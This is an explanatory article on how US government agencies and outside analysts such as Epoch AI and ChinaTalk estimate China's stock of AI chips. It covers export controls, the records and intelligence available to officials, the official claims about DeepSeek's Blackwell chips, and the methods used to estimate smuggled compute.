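# Government intelligence and open-source analysis of foreign AI compute stocks

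## What is a foreign compute stock, and who tries to count it?

A foreign compute stock is the total AI computing hardware that another country's companies and state bodies hold at a given date. The hardware consists mainly of specialised chips, which train AI models and then run them for users. Governments estimate foreign stocks from confidential trade records, criminal investigations and secret intelligence. Researchers and journalists rely on open-source analysis, which means estimation from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as company filings, trade statistics, court papers, satellite images and interviews. (It has nothing to do with open-source software.)

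Most of this work concerns China, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022 and wants to know whether the restrictions work. The most detailed public totals are open-source estimates. One comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The article could only express hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible figure of its own.

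### One unit for many chips

A raw chip count is nearly useless because one AI chip can do more than ten times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing rate. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's figure, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts at 1,979 trillion.

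Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the company designed for the Chinese market, equals about 0.15 H100e. A shipment of 100,000 H20s therefore adds about 15,000 H100e to China's stock. Nvidia's newer B200 equals about 2.5 H100e, so 6,000 of those would add the same amount.

The unit leaves out memory and software. The H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model to users, so the conversion understates its usefulness. The conversion may overstate Huawei's chips, because outsiders do not know how close those chips come to their advertised speed.

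Official totals need the same care. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second). Dividing by the H100's 8-bit rate gives about 800,000 H100e. If Chinese officials were counting 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed, the total would be about 1.6 million H100e.

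### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese organisations get computing power in four ways. They import chips lawfully, buy smuggled ones, buy chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei, and rent computing power from chips in other countries. The last of these is remote access. ChinaTalk estimated each source separately:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Records it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
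| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Customs entries, sellers' accounts, and export licences where the rules require them |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | False or incomplete shipping papers; court papers if investigators find the scheme |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Chinese company reports and share prospectuses; no US export record of the finished chip |
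| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | An export record for the chip, but usually none of who rents it |

Together these make about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Lawful imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and ChinaTalk could work from their filings. China's share of A100 sales before October 2022 is still partly guesswork because Nvidia sold the chip worldwide. Estimates are more reliable for the later models built for China.

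Smuggling sometimes leaves traces in official trade records. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, reports in *Geopolitics of AI* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

For domestic production, Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of ChinaTalk's 904,000 H100e. A mistake about one company would therefore shift the whole category.

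Remote access is the hardest of the four to count. Export documents can show that a chip went to a data centre in Malaysia, but not whether the centre's customer is Chinese. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served firms headquartered in China, and none would answer.

That may start to change. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports and writes and enforces export controls, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Data centres and exporters must also check who owns their customers. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote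 Access*, 2026), so it can do little to help reconstruct who rented what before then.

Analysts can choose whether to count rented chips in the total, and the choice changes the share that smuggled chips make up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers only chips that physically entered China. On that basis, smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the country's compute by Epoch's central estimate. On ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips are a quarter of the compute inside China but only a sixth of the total if it includes rented chips.

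ChinaTalk itself doubts that Chinese firms can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay on long-distance connections. This is not very convincing, since a training run takes place inside the foreign data centre and little has to cross the border during it. BIS evidently disagrees with ChinaTalk, as it wrote that its new restrictions would make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on such chips.

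### The dates of the controls

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of chips that exceeded limits on computing speed and chip-to-chip link speed, including Nvidia's A100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links but roughly the same computing speed as the A100 and H100. BIS restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the much slower H20.

In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 as well. In August BIS approved sales of the chip on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). By then China was beginning to restrict H20 imports.

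The largest opening is for the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip from 2024. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow its sale to China, and BIS issued a rule to that effect in January 2026. Officials judge applications case by case, and exports to China may not exceed half the volume that has gone to US customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think tank study, estimates that the rule could allow up to about one million chips. An H200 has the same processing rate as an H100, so a million of them would be more than double everything ChinaTalk counted as lawfully imported. But in early March 2026 Nvidia reportedly halted production of H200s for China while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports.

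### Why the number matters

The stated purpose of the controls is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the AI applications that depend on them. Even strict controls can fail if enough chips arrive by other routes, and only a count of the stock would show this. Without a count, according to ChinaTalk, judgements about whether the controls work rest on hunches.

Epoch's 90% range for compute smuggled into China through 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a gap of about twice what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. A US official who planned around the low end when the high end was true would probably be wrong about what Chinese laboratories could train and how soon. The official might also spend effort tightening the limits on lawful sales when most of China's chips were coming in unlawfully.

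A chip count limits capability only loosely, since chips break down or stand idle. ChinaTalk made a second estimate from demand, working back from the computing that Chinese models seem to need, and it also came to about 2.8 million H100e. This estimate assumes that about 20% of China's installed chips are working at any moment, and changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100e, so the agreement between the two estimates is only mildly reassuring.

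### Who does the counting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) comes closest to having the job of counting foreign compute, although its daily work is deciding on licences and catching violators. Export Administration handles licence applications, which the Defense, Energy and State Departments also review. Export Enforcement investigates violations and carries out end-use checks, which are official visits to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient the exporter named. BIS does not always write the rules it enforces. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule.

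The Justice Department prosecutes the criminal cases. Kessler (2026), the under secretary in charge of BIS, credited the bureau's agents in prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, with helping to obtain an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. Diversion here means moving a controlled chip from its declared buyer or destination to a prohibited one. Indictments are useful for counting chips because prosecutors often include quantities and dates.

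The US intelligence community, the agencies that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates, is responsible for secret collection. It includes the CIA, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The FBI is also a member, and because it is part of the Justice Department, it does both intelligence and law enforcement work.

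Outside government, Epoch AI builds its chip counts from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and press coverage, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced an early numerical estimate of chip smuggling. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit, traces illicit networks through corporate and trade records, and SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, follows chip factories and their suppliers. Much of the raw evidence comes from reporters at news outlets including the Financial Times, Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times, who have interviewed sellers and seen smuggled chips or contracts.

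These groups borrow heavily from one another. ChinaTalk took sales figures from Epoch and its smuggling figure for 2024 from CNAS. Epoch based part of its smuggling model on the CNAS method, and all three depend on what reporters happened to find. Agreement among their numbers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent counts would be.

### How intelligence reaches BIS

BIS is not part of the intelligence community. ODNI's archived *Members of the IC* page lists 18 organisations, including offices in the Energy, State and Treasury Departments but none in Commerce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence Community Establishment Provisions*, new members can be added by the president, or jointly by the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department concerned. The Washington Times (2024) reported that lawmakers and officials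 were discussing adding Commerce as a nineteenth member, and that a three-year pilot scheme to assess intelligence support for the department was under way.

So BIS depends on what others send it. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025) describes individual reports arriving ad hoc by email, in briefing books and over the phone. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, argues for closer cooperation and so has reason to stress the gaps, but official documents support parts of the account. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told Commerce to work more closely with the intelligence community on chip enforcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025).

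BIS also has its own Information Triage Unit, which reviews secret and public information about foreign buyers. The bureau writes reports on how risky particular foreign parties are and stores them on a classified site. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that few staff at the Defense and Energy Departments could open that site. This work is meant to help decide whether to trust a given buyer, and nothing in these descriptions assigns BIS the task of counting the chips in China.

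### What the public can learn of classified estimates

People outside government cannot read classified estimates of China's compute stock unless officials declassify them. The information that reaches the public comes through a few routes, some more trustworthy than others.

Sworn testimony ranks highest, because a witness who lies commits a crime and legislators can ask follow-up questions. Prepared statements to Congress such as Kessler's rank nearly as high, though officials choose what goes into them. Kessler gave exact figures for budgets and staff but did not estimate how many chips had reached China.

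Official documents come next. An agency has to answer for them, but they can contain errors and are often written for a purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which requests more money, gives an enforcement agent's average caseload as 26 in one passage and 23 in another. Indictments are also official documents, but they contain allegations. In the largest chip-smuggling case so far, against employees of the server maker Supermicro, prosecutors alleged the diversion of $2.5 billion in hardware. Epoch reads the indictment as explicitly placing $510 million worth of servers in China, and other passages in it as suggesting that prosecutors believe at least half of the chips got there.

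A named official speaking to the press or at a conference ranks lower, because the speaker risks their reputation but usually faces no penalty for a careless number. Anonymous officials rank last. Readers cannot tell what they had seen or why they were talking, and two newspapers with the same story may have the same source.

The ranking is a better guide to whether a source is honest than to whether its account is complete. An official can truthfully testify that the government has no evidence of a diversion even if nobody has looked for one, and an anonymous leak may be the only public sign of an estimate that named officials cannot discuss.

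## What can governments see that outside analysts cannot?

Most of the information that governments have and outside analysts lack comes from routine records of individual sales, which exporters, chip makers and banks give to officials. The law keeps nearly all of these records from the public. Governments also have secret intelligence, which is far harder for outsiders to judge. Anyone can read the rules on what an exporter must file, but the little that is public about secret intelligence on chips comes mainly from anonymous officials.

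### Export declarations

Companies that export goods from the United States usually have to file a declaration called Electronic Export Information. It contains the exporter's name, address and identification number and a detailed description of the product, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2014). It also lists the foreign recipient, destination, quantity and value. The Census Bureau uses these declarations to produce trade statistics, while BIS and Customs and Border Protection search them for unlawful exports.

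A BIS analyst could therefore add up every declared server shipment to one unfamiliar company in Malaysia. An outsider sees only totals for a country and a broad category of goods, which can be hard to interpret. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for SemiAnalysis, reports that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of the gap arises because China records the country where the goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figure.

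The category also includes ordinary servers, which are lawful to sell. To separate the AI servers from these, Nanos and colleagues divided total value by number of units. For Malaysia and Indonesia, this gave an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for an ordinary server. They reasonably concluded that many of the machines contain AI chips, but they inferred this from an average. An official with the individual declarations could look up the product and the recipient.

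The American declarations also have a large gap, because they cover only goods that leave the United States. When a Taiwanese factory sends a server straight to Malaysia, nobody files one, even though US export controls still apply to the chips inside. How much this matters depends on the route most diverted chips take. Nanos and colleagues believe that chips re-exported from the United States are the largest source. If so, the US government already holds a declaration for much of what China has obtained unlawfully. Many of those declarations would name a false final recipient, since the exporter fills them in and may have lied or believed a customer who did.

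Federal law (*13 USC 301(g)*, reproduced by ProPublica) exempts export declarations from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. The regulation in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires the Secretary to treat confidentiality and national security as important parts of that interest. According to the Census Bureau's *The Confidentiality of Your Electronic Export Information (EEI)* (2010), the only private parties who can see a declaration are the exporter, its agent and the carrier. Federal agencies can obtain it for official purposes. The secrecy protects exporters, whose rivals would otherwise learn their customers and prices.

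Ship manifests, the cargo lists that sea carriers submit to customs, are a partial exception. The public can obtain them, although a shipper may ask customs to withhold its name and address. They are little help in tracking AI servers, which are valuable enough to go by air.

### Licences and the reports that follow them

BIS learns more when a sale needs a licence. The application identifies the buyer, any middlemen and the final user, and describes what the chips are for, all before anything ships. BIS can also make the exporter report what it delivered.

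Approvals set an upper limit on lawful imports, but they can be a poor guide to what arrived. In February 2026, shipments of the H200 to China were still stalled over conditions built into the approvals, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). An estimate of China's stock that included the approved chips would have been too high. Officials can avoid this mistake by checking reports of actual deliveries, while outside analysts have to wait for a company to mention its sales.

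The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes licence applications, licensing decisions and evidence from investigations confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The congressional committees that oversee export controls can ask for this material, but a committee may not publish what it received in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

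Licence files cover only trade that needs a licence, and for years this left out the countries that matter most for smuggling. A buyer in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese owner could generally receive advanced chips without a licence. The November 2026 rule on remote access introduced a licence requirement for such sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, so the Bureau of Industry and Security should receive a record of the sale through either a licence application or a report.

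The same rule will produce the first official records of large rentals. Data centres that already supply significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 times 8), so the threshold is roughly 760 H100e. Smaller rentals will not need a licence under this part of the rule, so BIS will have no licence records of them.

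### Records from chip makers and banks

Exporters must keep records of their sales for five years, and BIS can demand to see them. The serial number is often the most useful item in these records. If investigators find a chip in China, the maker can use its serial number to look up when it sold the chip and to whom. Repair requests may show where the hardware went later.

Nvidia's sales records do not always identify the final user, because the company sells many of its chips to firms such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers and sell the servers. Investigators then need records from the server maker and perhaps a distributor. They also tend to request such records when they already suspect someone, so the records cover suspicious sales much better than the market as a whole.

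Congress can demand records too. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he would require the company to preserve all its documents on the matters before the committee (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A preservation demand does not yet give senators access to the documents. In the same opening statement Scott cited "troubling reports" of diversion but gave no official figure for it, although his committee oversees export controls.

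Evidence that government investigators collect can stay out of public view for a long time. In 2024, Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. No charges or court filings were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

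Under the Bank Secrecy Act, US banks must send a suspicious-activity report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network when they suspect that a payment involves a crime. In 2023 the network and BIS asked banks to mark reports about possible export-control evasion with a special term, so that analysts could find them. A typical report might describe a new company with few staff that receives tens of millions of dollars from China and pays nearly all of it to a server dealer.

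Such a payment can be used to estimate roughly how many chips were bought. At about $70,000 each, $70 million would buy around 1,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. But the bank does not see what was shipped, and the same money could have bought ordinary servers. US banks also see little of the business Asian companies do with one another through Asian banks. Outside analysts cannot lawfully get any of this material, because a bank may not reveal that it has filed a report.

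### Checks and tracking devices

The records discussed so far were all written by companies. An end-use check lets an official inspect the hardware itself and compare its serial numbers with the sales documents. This is good evidence of where the chips are on the day of the check.

Servers may not stay where inspectors find them. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025) describes smugglers who sent servers to data centres in countries that could lawfully buy them, then took the servers apart and moved the pieces to China. According to Bloomberg's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), they did this after the servers had passed an inspection by companies that develop server equipment. A government inspection on the same day would presumably also have found the servers in place.

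BIS can visit only a small share of the sites that receive controlled goods. David Peters, the bureau's head of enforcement, said in his prepared statement to a House subcommittee that its resources were "spread thin" (Peters (2026)). In China, checks also depend on the Chinese government's cooperation.

Tracking devices can follow a shipment after an inspector would have left. US authorities have hidden them in some shipments of advanced chips, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, an August 2025 Reuters report carried by The Nation. Reuters relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the practice. Five others in the server trade said they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro. The sources said BIS is usually involved, sometimes with the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations.

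Dell said it did not know of any such government initiative, and Nvidia said it did not put secret trackers in its products. Both statements are consistent with the report, because the agents could have acted without telling either company. Supermicro declined to comment on any tracking by US authorities.

A tracker provides excellent evidence about one shipment, but trackers are a poor guide to a national stock because the authorities use them only on select shipments already under investigation. If eight out of ten tracked shipments went to China, it would not follow that 80% of all shipments did, because agents would have picked those ten for looking suspicious. End-use checks have the same problem wherever BIS chooses the riskiest buyers. Reuters could not find out how often the authorities use trackers or when they began, so outsiders cannot correct for the selection.

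### One server from factory to China

A hypothetical server with eight B200 chips, or about 20 H100e, makes the gaps easier to see. It follows the route in The Information's account. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* gives more of that account, including that Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the servers in Southeast Asia before dealers took them apart. The account does not name the country, so this example uses Malaysia.

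| Stage | Official record | Other record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Taiwanese factory ships the server to Malaysia | Taiwanese export declaration; no US declaration on a direct route | Serial numbers and invoices at the chip and server makers |
| A Malaysian data centre, the first buyer, takes delivery | Malaysian import entry; a US licence or exporter's report if the sale came after the November 2026 rule | Bank record of the payment |
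| Engineers install and test the server | End-use check report, if BIS chose this site | The supplier's installation record |
| A dealer buys the server and dismantles it | Usually none; a suspicious-activity report if a US bank noticed the payment | Private contract or messages |
| The parts cross into China | Customs papers with a false description | Freight invoices |
| A Chinese data centre reassembles the server | None in the United States | The data centre's own inventory |

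The official records usually end when the first buyer resells the server. US rules may require a licence for that sale, but a smuggler doesn't apply for one. Someone counting from these records would keep the server's 20 H100e in Malaysia's stock instead of China's, possibly for years.

Investigators can sometimes work backwards from discovered hardware instead. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that a data centre in China contained Blackwell hardware, including a GB300 NVL72 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products. Bloomberg's reporters traced one GB300 rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). They could not force Gigabyte to disclose its sales records, but a government with that power could ask who bought the rack and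 what else the same customer ordered. Those records can help investigators get from one discovery to a count of chips.

### What Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore hold

For much of this route, Taiwan and Malaysia have better records than the United States. Taiwan's customs service holds the declarations for servers leaving Taiwanese factories, and Taiwanese authorities can question the manufacturers directly. Malaysian customs holds the import entries. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry also began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for the export or transit of American AI chips, so it learns of re-exports in advance when companies comply.

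Singapore's part is different because companies often buy through offices there and have the goods delivered elsewhere. Its company registry and banks can show who is behind a purchase even if the servers never enter the country. In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they or others had lied to suppliers about who would use certain servers. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the following month that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that Singapore did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore had asked the American and Malaysian authorities for information.

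Each government could see one part of the journey, and nobody had the whole of it until they compared records. Governments do not do this automatically, because their own confidentiality laws protect company data and a US export control is not law in Singapore or Malaysia. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. This might lead to more sharing, though a government under threat may also prefer not to find a large diversion in its own files.

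### Secret collection and why it stays secret

The US intelligence community can look for information that does not appear in any filing. An intercepted message between a dealer and a Chinese laboratory might contain the chip model, quantity and delivery date. A human source inside the laboratory might know how many chips are running, a number that ChinaTalk had to assume in its demand-based estimate. Classified satellite images can show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, usually in more detail than the commercial images that outsiders buy.

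No single intercept, human source or image gives a national total of AI chips. An intercept covers one deal, and a source may know about only one company. An image of a roof does not show whether the racks underneath contain Nvidia or Huawei chips. Intelligence analysts would still have to extrapolate from the cases they happened to see, as outside analysts do, although their cases would probably be better. There is no public record of how often US agencies have collected such material on chips.

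The agencies have a strong reason to keep their intelligence secret. If a dealer learns that the United States read his messages, he will change how he communicates and the information will stop. A human source who is exposed may go to prison or die.

This makes secret intelligence hard to use in a criminal trial, where defendants have a right to answer the evidence against them. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can examine the secret material in private and allow prosecutors to give the defence a summary instead. If the judge finds the summary unfair, the government may have to choose between revealing the material and losing part or all of its case. Prosecutors therefore prefer evidence that they can show in open court, such as seized emails, a cooperating witness or the signal from a tracking device. Agents may use an intelligence tip to find it. As a result,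 the quantities in an indictment can be much smaller than those the government believes went to China.

Public rules raise fewer legal problems. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so the bureau can act on secret evidence without publishing it. But BIS has to tell exporters whom to refuse, and naming a front company also warns the people who run it. Allies and businesses that lose sales also want to see proof. In its summary of the November rule, BIS wrote that the five newly covered countries presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" but did not say how many chips had gone through them.

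### The official claims about DeepSeek's chips

Officials have twice gone further and told a reporter what the government believed about DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. In January 2025, DeepSeek had surprised American observers with models that it said matched leading US ones at a fraction of the cost. Whether the company possessed restricted chips mattered a great deal to the debate over export controls.

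In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters, in an interview carried by the Taipei Times, that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of restricted H100s. The official also said the company had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade US export controls, and was trying to rent US chips in data centres there. But the official left out most of what an analyst would need. He or she did not say how many chips DeepSeek had or give details of the shell companies, and declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls.

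DeepSeek did not answer questions about how it had acquired its chips. Nvidia said it did not support parties that had violated US export controls, and that the controls had effectively shut it out of China's data-centre market. That reply covers Nvidia's own sales but not chips that others might have resold.

The next detailed claim came from journalists at The Information, who cited six people with knowledge of the matter. They reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips.

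The second official claim came on 23 February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its soon-to-be-released model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official again gave no quantity, and declined to say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia declined to comment and that DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond.

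The official's claim may not independently confirm The Information's story, although Reuters called it US government confirmation. The official may have relied partly on the same sources, or even on the story itself, and the only clearly new detail was the location. The official also spoke during a debate in Washington over H200 sales to China, and two former Biden administration officials immediately cited the claim as evidence in that debate.

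DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April. At first, the public evidence seemed to contradict the official, because Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. A group that included Huawei later said it had post-trained V4-Pro, the larger version, on at least 1,000 Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training adjusts a model that has already gone through the longest and most expensive stage of training, so this work doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for that stage.

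Much better evidence came from outside government in November 2026. For Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue examined V4's published weights, the numbers that make up the model. Weights begin as random values whose pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of that pattern survive training. DePue recovered the traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting seed and layout for one that would reproduce them.

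The smaller version, V4-Flash, matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores (the B200 or B300), and V4-Pro matched Blackwell chips with 152 (the GB200 or GB300). The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the matches were far stronger than chance would produce. DeepSeek could have created the starting values on one kind of chip and trained on another, but it is hard to see why it would. The official was very probably right about the type of chip.

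The rest of the February claim is unresolved. Analysts cannot tell from the weights where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them, so the company could have rented them abroad. According to The Decoder, the smugglers reportedly relied on servers with eight chips each, which fits V4-Flash. V4-Pro fits the smuggling account slightly less well. Nvidia mostly sells the GB200 and GB300 in much larger racks, so the chips for V4-Pro may have come by a different route.

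The June 2025 claim about H100s is even harder to test. DeepSeek has said it trained its earlier V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and DePue's method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100. No later evidence has settled whether the company had "large volumes" of the restricted H100s.

Analysts could learn almost nothing about the size of China's stock from the two official claims. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000. At 2.5 H100e each, even 6,000 Blackwells would equal 15,000 H100e, or about 0.5% of ChinaTalk's total for China.

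## How do outside analysts estimate smuggled compute?

Outside analysts cannot count smuggled chips directly, so they collect known cases and estimate how many remain unknown. In the most detailed attempt, published in April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reached this figure using two calculations. One starts with chips that left the lawful supply chain outside China, and the other starts with the dealers who sell them inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Each is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs and records the spread of the answers.

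### The list of known cases

The first calculation begins with a list of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025. Epoch's researchers took them from indictments and press investigations, left out attempts known to have failed, and converted the rest into H100e. The dozen entries total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

Two entries make up nearly nine tenths of that compute. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e, and the Singapore company Megaspeed for about 111,000. Megaspeed is included because Nvidia could not find some 50,000 of its chips in an audit. The smallest entry is six A100s held by a college student.

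Estimating the compute involved in the Supermicro case requires some guesswork, even though prosecutors have documented the case at length. US authorities arrested the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, on 19 March 2026. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British think tank BISI, the alleged scheme involved faked documents and dummy equipment that fooled auditors. Epoch estimated that the alleged $2.5 billion of hardware contained about 80,000 chips and assumed that half of them were B200s, at 2.5 H100e each. If all the chips had been H100s, they would have added only 80,000 H100e.

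### From allegations to a total

Some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch applied two kinds of discount. It assumed that reports are about 80% accurate overall (90% interval of 61% to 94%), and it gave each case its own range. For Supermicro, the range is $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers diverted to China. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is weaker, the range is from zero to the full 50,000 chips.

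The midpoints of those two ranges, plus the smaller cases in full, add up to about 190,000 H100e, and 80% of that is roughly 150,000. Megaspeed makes up more than a quarter of the reduced total, so the estimate would drop noticeably if all of its chips were found.

Epoch then divided the discounted total by a detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that investigators or journalists learn about. If they learn about a quarter of the chips, the true total is four times the number detected. With a median detection rate of about 25%, the diversion calculation gave a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

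The choice of detection rate affects the estimate more than any other input. A median of 530,000 H100e at 25% detection implies that about 130,000 were left after the discounts, slightly fewer than the midpoints would give. The table below is an illustration that holds this 130,000 fixed and changes only the detection rate, whereas Epoch's simulation varies all the inputs at once.

| Share of diverted chips detected | Implied total (H100e) |
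| --- | --- |
| 80% | about 160,000 |
| 60% | about 220,000 |
| 25% | about 530,000 |
| 10% | about 1.3 million |

The same evidence can therefore support totals that differ by a factor of eight. Epoch's report is inconsistent about the detection rate. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate, since both intervals have the same lower bound and nearly the same median.

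Epoch's choice of 25% was influenced by detection rates for other crimes, which were 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch chose a higher rate than is usual for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments too. This is reasonable, and the Supermicro case fits it. But tax authorities can audit taxpayers at random to learn how much evasion they normally miss, while nobody inspects a random sample of chip shipments, so Epoch had no comparable data to calibrate its rate.

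The detection rate also has to measure the share of chips detected, which may be quite different from the share of smugglers detected. Investigators probably notice a scheme worth billions sooner than a dealer with 60 chips, which would raise the rate. But cases take a long time to become public. BIS put a hold on shipments to the main buyer in the Supermicro case long before prosecutors announced the allegations. Many chips that were smuggled in late 2025 would not have appeared in any source by April 2026.

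### Counting the dealers instead

Epoch's second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. This is feasible because many dealers advertise, since selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors online in July 2024 and were in direct contact with 25. New York Times reporters found nearly 100 stores the following month and spoke to 11.

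The method and most of the numbers for 2024 come from the earlier CNAS study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). It estimates that there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, which gives roughly 120,000 chips a year. Epoch also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find, with buyers arranging the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 145,000 chips.

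The sales figure is the weak part of the estimate. When Grunewald and Fist averaged the news reports, they got only about 200 chips per dealer per year. If that were typical, 75 dealers would sell 15,000 chips a year, around an eighth of the figure above. They assumed much higher sales because reporters had also described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the biggest smugglers may avoid reporters. Both reasons are plausible, but most of the estimated volume comes from large sales that nobody has observed.

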